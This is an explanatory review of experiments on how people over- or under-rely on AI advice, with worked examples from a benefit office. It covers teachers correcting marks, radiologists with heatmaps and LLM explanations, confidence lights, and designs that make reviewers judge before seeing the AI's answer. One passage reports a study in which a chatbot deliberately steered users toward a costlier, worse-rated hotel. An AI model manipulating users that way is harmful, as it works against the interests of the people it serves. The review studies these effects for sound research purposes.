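People's opinion of AI is a poor predictor of which of its mistakes they will correct. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to review a student's exercise that had received 5 out of 10. About half were told that a colleague had given the mark, and the rest that an AI had. A list beside the exercise showed which of the five answers were correct. Some teachers reviewed an exercise that deserved 8, so the 5 was too harsh, and others reviewed one that deserved 2, so the 5 was too lenient.

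The researchers measured how far each teacher's own mark was from the fair one. When the 5 was too harsh, teachers' marks were off by an average of 1.38 points if the 5 came from a colleague and 1.58 if it came from an AI. After adjustment, the difference was 0.30 points, or 22% (P = 0.003). When the 5 was too lenient, the averages were 1.93 for a colleague and 1.81 for an AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

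Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, a press account of the experiment, describes teachers as less likely to correct a harsh mark from an AI. But the 22% is a difference in how far teachers moved the mark, which could mean that fewer teachers changed it or that they changed it by less. It is also small next to the error that teachers left in place under either label, so most of the problem was the presence of a suggested mark, whoever had given it. The suggested mark was three points off, and teachers removed only about half of that when it was too harsh and less when it was too lenient, although the list made the fair mark easy to work out.

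The press account also describes younger, more educated and technologically confident teachers as the most deferential. Goulas and colleagues urge caution because the confidence intervals for some of these groups overlap.

The researchers' explanation for the main result, which they attribute mostly to teachers seeing a strict AI as competent, is also uncertain. Teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's whether the mark was harsh or lenient, and they gave these ratings after marking, when they may have been justifying what they had just done. The experiment does show that teachers can rate an AI's ability below a colleague's and still correct its harsh mark less than they correct the colleague's. Because every suggested mark was wrong, it cannot show how often the same teachers would have rejected a good one.

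### How one person makes both errors

A reviewer who gives the AI about the same weight on every case will rely on it too much where it performs poorly and too little where it performs well. This habit could explain both why the mammogram readers followed wrong suggestions and why the chest radiologists gave good predictions too little weight.

Suppose a caseworker in the benefit office initially disagrees with the AI on 200 claims. In 100 of them, the question is whether the income adds up, and the AI is right about 90. In the other 100, the question is who lives in the household, which the AI cannot tell from the documents, and it is right about only 20. The caseworker does not know that the AI's accuracy differs between the two kinds of claim and switches to its answer half of the time on both. After the office warns its staff that the AI makes mistakes, the caseworker switches only 30%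 of the time.

| | Gives way on 50% | After the warning (30%) | Gives way on income only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income: correct outputs rejected | 45 | 63 | 0 |
| Income: wrong outputs accepted | 5 | 3 | 10 |
| Household: correct outputs rejected | 10 | 14 | 20 |
| Household: wrong outputs accepted | 40 | 24 | 0 |
| **Total errors** | **100** | **104** | **30** |

With the warning, the caseworker accepts 27 wrong outputs instead of 45 but rejects 77 correct ones instead of 55, so total errors rise slightly. Knowing which kind of claim the AI is bad at cuts total errors by 70%.

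The hotline screeners had something close to this knowledge, because the call and the records gave them a separate view of each family. The radiologists had the harder task of working out how much new information the AI's prediction gave them, since it was based on the same image they had examined. An office could try telling its reviewers what the AI has already taken into account, but Huang and colleagues told their doctors that the AI had already taken the dipstick result into account, and it made little difference.

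## What explanations, confidence ratings and counterarguments do

Few reviewers know which kinds of case their AI gets wrong, so designers try to supply that knowledge by showing, beside each output, the reasons for it, a rating of how likely it is to be right, or the arguments against it. Any of these should lead reviewers to reject more of the wrong outputs without rejecting more of the right ones.

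### Explanations that are easy to check

An explanation gives the reviewer something to check, and bad reasons give them reason to doubt the answer. But people may find an answer more convincing just because it comes with reasons. Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer, whether or not it was right.

Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues suggested in 2023 that whether explanations reduce overreliance on AI depends on how much effort they take to check. Someone who gets an answer with an explanation can accept the answer, check the explanation or do the task themselves. If checking the explanation is as hard as doing the task, many people will accept the answer. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) describes an earlier experiment in which an AI summarised a passage and explained its summary,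 but checking the explanation took about as much work as reading the passage.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea in five studies, in which 731 online workers had to find the right exit from a maze and an AI suggested one. Turn-by-turn directions to the AI's exit did not reduce overreliance at any level of difficulty, because following them took as much work as solving the maze. Drawing the AI's route on the maze reduced overreliance when the drawing showed where the route ran into a wall, especially if the line changed colour there. The effect was largest on the hardest mazes. Explanations made no difference on easy mazes, because people could solve them without help.

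A bonus for correct answers also reduced overreliance, unlike the very small one in the emissions task.

Mazes suit this kind of explanation unusually well because anyone can see that a route through a wall is wrong. Some of a benefit office's work is similar. If the software labels a claim "query" because the payslip shows a higher income than the form, it can put a box around both numbers, and the caseworker can check them in seconds. With an explanation such as "unusual household profile", the caseworker would have to go back through the whole file.

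Even the boxes help reviewers check only what the AI considered. Suppose the software labels a claim "pay" and puts boxes around two matching incomes, one of them on a payslip. If the claimant has a second job that isn't on the payslip, the explanation is accurate and easy to check, but it doesn't help the reviewer discover that job.

Romeo and Conti concluded from their review that explanations often fail to improve accuracy or reduce automation bias. They warn that both very technical and very simple explanations can reinforce misplaced trust, particularly among less experienced professionals who know little about AI. Reviewers therefore need explanations they can easily check as well as read.

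### Heatmaps on mammograms

A heatmap colours the parts of an image that most influenced the AI's output. If the colour falls on normal tissue, a radiologist can see this at a glance and has a reason to doubt the output.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 test of heatmaps that Filippo Pesapane and colleagues in Milan published in *European Radiology*. Six breast radiologists rated 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart. They worked first without AI, then with an AI's suggested category on a scale like BI-RADS, and finally with the category and a heatmap. The researchers had moved 30% of the AI's categories one step up or down the scale without telling the radiologists. The table shows the share of these altered cases in which the wrong category misled the radiologist.

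| | AI category only | With heatmap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Category shown before the radiologist decided | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| Category shown after a first reading | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

When the category came first, the share of cases in which a wrong category misled the two least experienced radiologists fell from 41.7% to 20.0% with the heatmap, or from 25 cases to 12. For the two most experienced, it fell from 30.0% to about one case in six.

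Some of the improvement could come from practice or growing suspicion of the AI, because everyone used the heatmap last. By then, they had already rated the same mammograms twice and spent a whole session with an AI that was often wrong. The researchers' adjusted estimate of the improvement is also smaller than the raw drop from 36% to 18%. In that estimate, the odds of being misled by a category shown first were 0.56 times as high with the heatmap as without it, which would lower 36% to about 24%.

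The errors were also artificial. The researchers changed the category, but the heatmap presumably still showed the AI's original finding, so the two may not have matched. When an AI makes its own mistake, the category and the heatmap come from the same faulty analysis, so a radiologist may have less chance of noticing a conflict.

On the unaltered cases, radiologists' accuracy rose from 86.2% without AI to 90.1% with the AI and heatmap. With the heatmap, they evidently still accepted enough good advice to benefit from the AI, but this comparison cannot separate the heatmap's effect from the AI's.

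Other evidence on heatmaps and similar explanations is less encouraging. In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, a heatmap alone did not make four readers more accurate, but a heatmap combined with a rating of the AI's certainty improved their accuracy by 2.8%. The readers found the heatmap unintuitive because it mostly coloured the tissue at the edge of a tumour, while they looked at features of the tumour itself. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues with a deliberately biased AI. Clinicians were right 61.7% of the time with its predictions alone and 63.9% with explanations added, a difference that could be due to chance.

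### Explanations from a language model

A language model can generate an explanation for any diagnosis, including a wrong one. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 radiologists in the United States each diagnosed 20 published cases from a scan and a short description. One group worked without AI. The others saw output from GPT-4, an older model, in one of three formats, and the researchers did not remove its mistakes.

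| | Diagnosis only | Ranked list of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4's own accuracy | 75% | 65% (first on the list) | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
| Wrong diagnoses followed | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that such reasoning helps doctors find and correct the model's errors. The bottom row of the table gives little support for this, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with no explanation.

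Part of the gain probably came from better advice, since GPT-4 got one more case right when it reasoned step by step than when it gave only a diagnosis. Seeing the reasoning may also have led radiologists to accept correct diagnoses they would otherwise have rejected. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained after the researchers adjusted for whether the output was right. It was no longer significant when they included only cases where GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, but this excluded many of the cases where the format could matter most.

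When the model's first choice in the ranked list was wrong, radiologists still gave it as their own answer in most cases. This is surprising because doctors draw up such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too soon, but a ranked list still recommends the answer at the top. Some radiologists would have made the same mistake without the AI, as happened in the Spanish consultations, and the list had its own set of wrong cases, which may have been harder.

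### A traffic light for doctors

With an explanation, the reviewer still has to work out whether the AI is right, while a confidence rating estimates how likely that is. Ideally the rating is a calibrated probability, meaning that 80% of the outputs rated 80%, for example, are correct. Reviewers could then focus on the outputs with low ratings.

Qazi and colleagues tested a remedy for overreliance in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026). They gave 72 doctors with AI training six written cases and optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into the advice for three cases. One group saw only the advice. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a coloured light for each case.

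According to the trial's registration, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rated their confidence in the advice, and the average set the colour of the light. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was at least that high but below 100%, and green if it was 100%. A standard safety warning stayed on the screen even when the light was green.

Doctors who saw the two cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The final diagnosis counted heavily in this score. According to a copy of the registration on Syfrah (2026), doctors earned 18 points for the most accurate diagnosis, 9 for a reasonable one and 1 for each relevant finding.

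In Qazi and colleagues' earlier trial, flawed advice lowered scores by 14 points. If it lowered them by a similar amount in this trial, the cues recovered about half of the loss, though the confidence interval runs from a tenth to nearly all of it. The comparison is rough because the trials used different doctors and different versions of ChatGPT.

The trial tested the two cues together, so it cannot show which one helped. The figure for ChatGPT's general accuracy is the same for every case, so it can make doctors more or less willing to follow the advice overall. Of the two cues, only the light can help them identify which advice to doubt.

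### When the warning is wrong

The gain of 7.6 points is an average over all six cases, so doctors may have done worse on some of them. The average would be about the same if they gained 15 points on the three cases with flawed advice and nothing on the others, or if they gained 20 points on those three and lost 5 on the others because a red light led them to reject good advice. The researchers planned to compare results by colour, but testing the effect of wrong warnings would also require separating red lights on good advice from red lights on bad advice.

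The light could probably detect errors more easily in the trial than it could in a hospital. People had inserted the trial's errors into the advice, and the three models that rated it might well not have made those errors themselves. In a hospital, the light would have to detect ChatGPT's own mistakes, and one of the three raters, GPT-5.1, would be rating its own output. A model that recommends a wrong diagnosis may also rate it highly, and the other two models may make the same mistake.

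A missing warning could then do harm by reassuring the doctor. Suppose a hospital's AI gives 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and doctors without a light catch 40 of the errors. With a light, they check more carefully when it is red and catch 80% of the errors there. When it is orange or green they relax, and catch only 10%. (These figures are invented.)

| | No light | Red on 70 of the errors | Red on 30 of the errors |
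| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Caught when the light is red | – | 56 | 24 |
| Caught otherwise | 40 | 3 | 7 |
| **Total errors caught** | **40** | **59** | **31** |

On these assumptions, the light helps only if it turns red for at least 43 of the 100 errors. The better light helps a great deal, but doctors with the worse one catch fewer errors than they did with no light. How much real doctors relax when the light is green is unknown, but the effect could be large, since the mammogram readers overlooked far more cancers when their software had left them unmarked.

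False warnings can also do harm. A red light on good advice may lead a doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis, and a doctor who sees many false red lights may stop paying attention to any red light.

The closest evidence on wrong ratings comes from *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, in which trainee radiologists saw an AI's risk estimates beside breast images. Wrong estimates did not significantly reduce the accuracy of the trainees' BI-RADS ratings but significantly worsened their decisions about what to do next, so a hospital that checked only the BI-RADS ratings would have missed most of the harm. In 19.4% of the cases where a trainee chose the right category, the trainee still changed the patient's management to fit the wrong estimate.

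### Disclaimers, highlighted words and hidden answers

A warning can also work by making people more cautious about all advice. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three ways of presenting advice from GPT-4o to about 400 online workers. Each person answered two hard logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered each question before and after seeing the advice. Half of the advice on the logic questions was wrong.

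One group saw a disclaimer under the advice, asking them to verify it. In a second group, red and pink highlighting marked the words to which the model had given a low probability. This is a doubtful guide to truth, because a word can have a low probability simply when several synonyms would have done as well. A third group saw an argument that supported an answer without stating it, so they had to work out what the answer was. (This is different from delaying the AI's answer until people have given their own, which the experiment did for everyone.)

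The first two rows of the table show the results for the logic questions when a person's first answer differed from the advice. The other rows, calculated from those rates, show how often people would choose correctly between their own answer and the AI's, depending on how often the advice is good in such disagreements.

| | Advice only | Disclaimer | Highlighted words | Hidden answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
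| Good advice followed | 66% | 71% | 52% | 58% |
| Bad advice rejected | 44% | 56% | 62% | 63% |
| Right choices if 50% of advice is good | 55% | 64% | 57% | 61% |
| Right choices if 90% of advice is good | 64% | 70% | 53% | 59% |

Highlighting words and hiding the answer both made people significantly better at rejecting bad advice. They also seem to have made people follow less of the good advice, though both drops could be due to chance. If the drops are real, both methods help when half the advice is bad but do harm when most of it is good, as it would be in most workplaces.

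The jar task gives firmer evidence of this drawback. When people had to do the final calculation themselves, the share who moved their answers at all toward good advice fell from 91% to 67%, a drop that is very unlikely to be due to chance. The share who ignored bad advice rose from 15% to 43%. Some people probably decided that the arithmetic wasn't worth doing, whether the advice was good or bad.

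On the logic questions, only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio of following good advice to following bad advice (P = 0.04). But the researchers did not correct for their many comparisons, and the improvement did not recur in the jar task. In the follow-up to the 1999 flight experiment, putting the word "Verify" beside every recommendation made no difference. Bo and colleagues also expect people to stop noticing a disclaimer that never changes. Their study may have been too short to show this, since the median participant finished in under ten minutes.

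None of the methods significantly changed the accuracy of people's final answers. On the logic questions, accuracy across all groups rose from 36.0% before the advice to 46.1% after it. It would have reached 62.1% if people had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the advised one. People's confidence also rose more when they were wrong to accept or reject the advice than when they were right, so a reviewer's confidence would be a poor guide to which decisions need a second look.

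### Arguments for and against

An AI can set out the case for and against several answers and let the reviewer choose, instead of defending one answer. Miller proposed the idea and called it evaluative AI. This approach should make a wrong answer easier to reject, because the reviewer sees that answer's weaknesses and at least one alternative.

Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, ran an experiment on people reporting illegal posts. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, anyone can report one to a platform, but the report has to explain why the post is illegal. The researchers showed 450 people in Germany a mock social media feed with ten harmless posts and two illegal ones, such as hate speech or an offer to sell drugs. For each illegal post, participants had to choose the legal provision it broke and give their reasons.

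A third of the participants worked without AI. Another third saw one suggested provision, already highlighted, with a short rationale. The rest saw arguments for and against the possible provisions, with none selected. In both AI groups, the AI was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other. When it was wrong, the display with arguments for and against gave stronger support to the wrong provision than to the others, so it still steered people toward the same mistake.

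| | One suggestion with a rationale | Arguments for and against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right provision chosen, AI right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Right provision chosen, AI wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Median time, AI right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

People who saw arguments on both sides chose the right provision far more often when the AI was wrong. When it was right, they took about half a minute longer, a difference of borderline statistical significance. They may also have been slightly less accurate, but that gap could be due to chance. The researchers made a prediction about speed only for posts where the AI was right, so there is no comparable figure for posts where it was wrong.

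If the gap of 4.7 points under correct advice is real, the better display depends on how often the AI is right. With an AI that is right 70% of the time, people would choose the right provision about 80% of the time with the arguments and 75% with the single suggestion. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, those figures would be about 82% and 85%. The two displays would be equally accurate when the AI is right about 86% of the time. If the gap is only chance, the arguments are at least as accurate at every level of AI accuracy, but they take longer.

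The benefit also varied with the kind of error, and was largest for near misses, where the AI favoured a provision close in meaning to the right one. In the statistical model, the odds of a correct choice were about 11 times as high with the arguments for near misses and about four times as high for provisions that were too broad, but no higher for irrelevant ones. Sekwenz and colleagues nevertheless describe an advantage for all three. People given a single suggestion were already fairly good at rejecting irrelevant provisions, so there was less room for the arguments to improve their choices. This pattern is useful because plausible errors are the kind reviewers are least likely to notice unaided.

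The arguments may not be the only reason people made fewer mistakes. The single suggestion was highlighted, whereas people who saw the arguments had to choose for themselves. Removing the highlight but keeping the rationale might have prevented some of the mistakes. In the second display, many of the less relevant provisions also had only minimal or placeholder text, which may have helped people narrow the options. A fairer test would add a group that saw the same provisions with none highlighted and no arguments against them.

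Two trained raters found no reliable difference among the three groups, including the one without AI, in how well people explained their choice of provision. The arguments did not make people more restrained either. When the AI favoured a provision that was too broad, 91.7% of those who saw the arguments chose a severe action such as removal, compared with 81.5% of those who saw one suggestion, though this difference could be due to chance. The researchers also excluded some participants for reporting harmless posts, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether either display encourages needless reports.

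Sekwenz and colleagues suggest showing the arguments only when the model's confidence is low or the user's choice conflicts with its suggestion, which would avoid slowing people down on easy posts. But when the model was confidently wrong, people would then see a single suggestion, and fewer than half of the participants who had that display avoided the model's errors.

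## Having reviewers judge before they see the AI output

Most of these displays still show reviewers the AI's answer before they have reached their own. Designers can change that order through cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they accept an output. Doctors used versions of it before AI, such as checklists, a pause before settling on a diagnosis, or a requirement to rule out an alternative first.

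Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argue that people rarely weigh each recommendation separately. Careful thought takes effort, so they settle on a general rule, such as "the AI is usually right", and follow it. Cognitive forcing interrupts that habit at the moment of decision. In the benefit office, it could take three forms:

- **Judging first.** The caseworker reads the claim and records "pay" or "query", then sees the AI's label and can change the answer. This should reduce anchoring, and a disagreement gives the caseworker a reason to look again.
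- **Seeing the label on request.** The label stays hidden until the caseworker clicks for it. People sometimes resist advice they didn't ask for, and those who do ask should pay more attention to it.
- **Waiting.** The label appears after a delay. The caseworker will probably form an opinion in the meantime and can then compare it with the AI's reasons.

### The meal experiment

Buçinca and colleagues tested all three on 199 online workers in the United States. For each photograph of a meal, the workers chose which ingredient to remove to cut the most carbohydrate, then picked a replacement with a similar flavour, with about ten options for each choice. A simulated AI suggested both changes. On a quarter of the meals, it overlooked the ingredient highest in carbohydrate and suggested removing the second highest.

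Some people worked without the AI. Others immediately saw its suggestion and an explanation, in some cases with a confidence rating. The rest either judged before seeing the suggestion, clicked to see it, or waited 30 seconds for it. The table shows the results for choosing which ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right choice, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
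| Right choice when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing lowered overreliance by a quarter and recovered nearly half of the accuracy that people lost to wrong suggestions. On meals where the AI's suggestion was wrong, people in the forcing conditions still did much worse than people who had no AI. When the researchers counted both choices together, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance.

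Forcing did not improve accuracy across all meals. A gain of 19 points on a quarter of the meals should have raised the total by about five points, but it rose by only one. People with the forcing designs must therefore have done about five points worse when the AI was right. (This is a rough estimate, because the published averages are rounded and adjusted.)

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, and the paper mostly reports their results together. The experiment therefore cannot show whether judging first works better than a 30-second wait.

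Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, but the average ratings only partly support this. People rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ordinary displays, but rated the two about the same for trust, preference and difficulty. The stronger evidence is that people who liked and trusted the system less tended to do better when the AI was wrong. However, they gave these ratings after the task, so some may have trusted the AI less because they had noticed its mistakes.

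The researchers also measured how much each person enjoys effortful thinking, a trait called need for cognition. In the higher-scoring half, forcing reduced overreliance from 77% to 57%. In the lower-scoring half, it fell from 50% to 37%, which could be due to chance. The lower-scoring half started lower because they more often chose some other wrong ingredient, not because they were right more often.

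In Buçinca and colleagues' study, forcing helped both people who already like to think hard and everyone else. When the AI was wrong, the share who removed the right ingredient rose by 21 points in the first group and 17 in the second. The benefit looks more unequal when both choices had to be right, with gains of nine points and three. The researchers conclude that forcing mainly helps the first group and could widen the gap between the two, and they may be right.

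### Searching a mammogram before the marks appear

Kunar ran two experiments on when software should show its marks. One was the experiment in which students missed the most cancers on unmarked images. Each experiment had 20 students, who judged 1,000 images under each arrangement, and a tenth of the images had cancer.

In the first experiment, students either saw the marks with the image or could request them after giving a first answer. They requested marks on only 34% of images, about as often when there was no cancer as when there was one. With marks on request, students missed more cancers (32% compared with 26%) but raised fewer false alarms (17% compared with 30%). Both changes make sense because the students saw fewer marks, whether correct or incorrect.

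In the second experiment, students always saw the marks after giving a first answer, and could then change that answer. They missed 21% of cancers, compared with 29% when the marks appeared immediately, and false alarms did not clearly differ. Kunar recommends this order as the default in all clinical settings.

The improvement came from images where the software had marked the wrong place. Judging first made no significant difference when the software gave no mark at all for a cancer, which is the hardest kind of error for a reviewer to catch. When the mark was correct, misses rose from 6% to 11%, perhaps because students stuck to their first answer.

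Even the improvement on misplaced marks may not reflect better searching. Students spent about 0.5 seconds on their second answer and 1.25 seconds on their first. Kunar suggests that they took the mark as a sign that they had missed something, rather than searching again. They only had to say whether a cancer was present, not where it was. A student who changed "absent" to "present" because of a misplaced mark therefore got credit for a cancer they may never have seen. A radiologist who did the same would recall the right woman but might investigate the wrong spot.

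The balance would also change with better software. The software in Kunar's experiments marked 60% of the cancers correctly. If it marked nearly all of them, the extra misses on correctly marked cancers would matter more and the gain on misplaced marks less.

### A less thorough first search

People who know they will see a program's marks later may search less carefully than they would alone. Kunar describes an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which readers searched an image first without the software's marks and then with them. During the first search, they looked at less of the image than people did when no marks would follow. Du-Crow and colleagues suggest that the software acts as a "safety net" because readers expect it to find whatever they miss.

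Kunar disputes this because students who searched first missed fewer cancers than students who saw the marks at once. Du-Crow and colleagues, however, compared searching first with searching without any software. Both findings could be right, since searching first may be better than seeing the marks at once but still worse, on images the software leaves unmarked, than working without the software. Looking at less of an image does not always mean missing more, so the eye-tracking result is only indirect evidence of harm.

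The result also matters for measures of reliance that compare a first answer with a final one. If the first answers are careless, they don't show what people would have decided without the AI, so the AI will look more useful than it is.

Experienced professionals may also gain little from judging first. In the Milan test of heatmaps, a wrong AI category misled radiologists almost as often when they saw it after making their own reading as when they saw it before.

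### Matching faces

Border officers and shop staff compare faces with identity photographs, and some AI systems now do this better than people. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) had people in Germany decide whether two photographs showed the same man. The AI judged 92.5% of the pairs correctly.

In one experiment, 80 people saw the AI's answer beside half of the pairs and could ask for it on the rest. They asked 26.5% of the time. When the AI was right, they made slightly more mistakes if its answer was available on request than if it was shown automatically (P = 0.049). When the AI was wrong, they may have made fewer mistakes with the answer on request, but that difference could be due to chance. Overall accuracy was about the same either way.

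People followed the AI more often when they asked for its answer than when the answer appeared automatically, probably because they asked when they were unsure. Having control over a system may also make people more likely to follow it. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023), a paper on ophthalmologists' views of anchoring, describes an experiment in which people who believed they had customised a recommendation system followed it more, whether or not it was right. Showing the AI's answer only on request therefore protects people from over-relying on it mainly in cases where they don't ask.

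In the last experiment, 86 people judged some pairs with the AI's answer shown alongside. For other pairs, they answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs. The table shows mistakes as a share of all decisions.

| | AI answer shown at once | Own answer first, AI shown if it disagrees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rejected a correct AI answer | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Accepted a wrong AI answer after seeing it | 2.1% | 0.9% |
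| Made the same mistake as the AI, so never saw its answer | – | 1.9% |
| **Total mistakes** | **7.7%** | **6.8%** |

Kokje and colleagues conclude that delayed or selective advice can reduce overreliance but also makes people use less of the correct advice. The experiment with advice on request supports this conclusion, but the last experiment does not, because people who answered first rejected fewer correct answers. They appear more resistant to good advice only if we count just the cases where they saw it, and in those cases they had already given a different answer.

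In those disagreements, people were good at telling which advice to take. They switched 59% of the time when their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, but only 16% of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong. In the hotel review experiment, by contrast, people switched at nearly the same rate in both situations.

This design's weakness is that it gives no warning when the person and the AI make the same mistake. Counting those cases, people who answered first agreed with more of the AI's wrong answers than people who saw the AI's answers from the start (2.8% of all decisions compared with 2.1%). The reason is unclear, since an AI answer that matched their own would hardly have made them reconsider. They may have given their first answers less carefully because they expected an alert if the AI disagreed, as Du-Crow's idea of a safety net implies.

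The AI was wrong on only three of the 40 pairs in each condition, so these results are based on few AI errors. The difference in total mistakes could also be due to chance.

### Where forcing did not help

Shrika Vejandla and colleagues tested three forcing designs on 373 people making decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatry. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of the designs reduced the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition.

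One possible reason is that judging first helps only if people can judge the case well themselves. Most adults can compare two faces, but someone who doesn't know which signs predict violence has little basis for rejecting a wrong recommendation.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested whether it helps to make people respond to a warning. They had 150 people plan a trip and research a presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer them, for example toward a more expensive hotel with worse ratings. With no warnings, people went along with 71.7% of these attempts. A warning they could dismiss lowered this to 53.7%. When they had to write a reply to the warning before continuing, the figure was 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from either of the others. The groups were small, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from the written reply.

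Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) also tested prompts shown after people had seen the AI output. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article, each with a plan and a draft from a language model. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error that carried over into the draft. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to consider what would happen if the most important step failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed".

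People prompted to look for assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and those prompted to consider a failed step accepted it most often. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that looking for assumptions reduced overreliance the most. However, the only significant difference was between those two groups, so neither prompt clearly did better than no prompt. People rated the combination of prompts most helpful, but it did not make them significantly more accurate.

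As published, the researchers' adjusted analysis contradicts their unadjusted results. After they accounted for differences between people and tasks, the group that looked for assumptions had the lowest accuracy instead of the highest. The order of all four groups is exactly reversed, and so is the comparison between faulty and sound plans. The researchers may have coded right and wrong answers the wrong way round in the adjusted analysis. If so, looking for assumptions did help, and by more than the unadjusted results suggest.

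### When the extra time is worth it

Judging first takes away much of the time that the AI was supposed to save. Suppose a caseworker in the benefit office needs 30 seconds to confirm a label, but two minutes to reach a judgment before seeing it. Over 1,000 claims, judging first takes another 25 hours. Suppose also that it raises the share of AI errors the caseworker catches from 40% to 60%, and the share of correct outputs wrongly overridden from 1% to 2%. (These figures are invented.)

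| Share of AI outputs that are wrong | Extra AI errors caught | Extra correct outputs overridden | Change in total errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 40 | 8 | 32 fewer |
| 5% | 10 | 9.5 | About the same |
| 1% | 2 | 9.9 | About 8 more |

The office spends 25 extra hours in every row. If the AI is wrong on a fifth of claims, that is about 47 minutes for each error removed. If the AI is wrong on 1% of claims, the extra work increases the total number of errors. It would then break even only if an accepted AI error did about five times as much harm as a mistaken override, before counting the extra hours.

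Kokje and colleagues similarly recommend delayed AI advice for high-risk work such as passport control or healthcare, where some extra scepticism is worth having, and immediate advice for low-risk work where speed matters more. They add that when an AI is far more accurate than people, rejecting its correct answers becomes the bigger concern. These two points can conflict, because face matching at a border can be both high-risk and a task on which the AI is far more accurate.

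The other forms of forcing take less time. A 30-second wait on every claim would add a little over eight hours per 1,000 claims, but caseworkers might not use the wait to assess the claim. Hiding the label until someone asks for it adds almost no time, but the students asked for help on only about a third of cases, and the face matchers on about a quarter.

Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the most effective forcing designs on only a small share of cases, where they are likely to improve the decision. If the office knew that its AI was wrong on 20% of claims about who lives in a household and 1% of claims about income, caseworkers could judge the household claims before seeing the AI's label and check the label on the rest.

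## Which cases to automate and which to send to people

An office that knows which cases its AI handles reliably could stop checking them. For each claim, the benefit office can let the AI decide alone, send the claim to a caseworker with the AI's score, or send it without the score. Selective automation means letting the AI decide some cases alone and sending the rest to people.

The obvious plan is to automate the claims on which the AI is most confident. How confident it has to be depends on how well caseworkers do on the same claims, which in turn depends on what the software shows them. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, propose a way to find the cut-off and test it on fact-checking. (Agarwal and Moehring also worked on the X-ray experiment.)

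### Comparing people with the AI at each score

In their method, x is the AI's score for a statement, a calibrated probability that it is true. An AI deciding alone calls a statement true if x is above 0.5 and false if it is below, so its chance of being right is the larger of x and 1 − x:

accuracy of the AI alone = max(x, 1 − x)

At a score of 0.9 or 0.1, the AI is right 90% of the time. At 0.5 it might as well toss a coin.

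V(x) is the share of statements with score x that people judge correctly when they can see the score. The rule is then:

automate if V(x) is less than max(x, 1 − x)

People who used the score perfectly would never do worse than the AI, because they could always follow the score. V(x) falls below the AI's accuracy only when people depart from the score too often or on the wrong cases. The office doesn't need to know why they do so, because V(x) already includes the effect of any bias or carelessness.

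One experiment in which everyone sees the exact score is enough to estimate V(x) at every score. The researchers then use V(x) to predict how well people would do under untested arrangements. This assumes that accuracy depends only on the probability people see. For example, people told that a statement has a 70% chance of being true should do equally well whether all such statements scored 0.7 or half scored 0.5 and half scored 0.9.

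### The fact-checking experiment

In July 2024, 1,501 adults in the United States each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia. About two-thirds of the statements were true. Everyone saw a calibrated score from GPT-4o, which had no internet access, but they could search the web themselves. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and more accurate probabilities gave them a better chance of winning another $20.

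Overall, people were right 73.5% of the time and the AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time, but there were large differences between cases.

| AI score (x) | AI alone | People who saw the score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.24 | 76% | 73% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 62% |
| 0.57 | 57% | 64% |
| 0.81 | 81% | 79% |

People did better than the AI when the score was between 0.33 and 0.69, and worse outside that range. The best policy by this rule is therefore to automate statements with scores below 0.33 or above 0.69 and send the rest to people.

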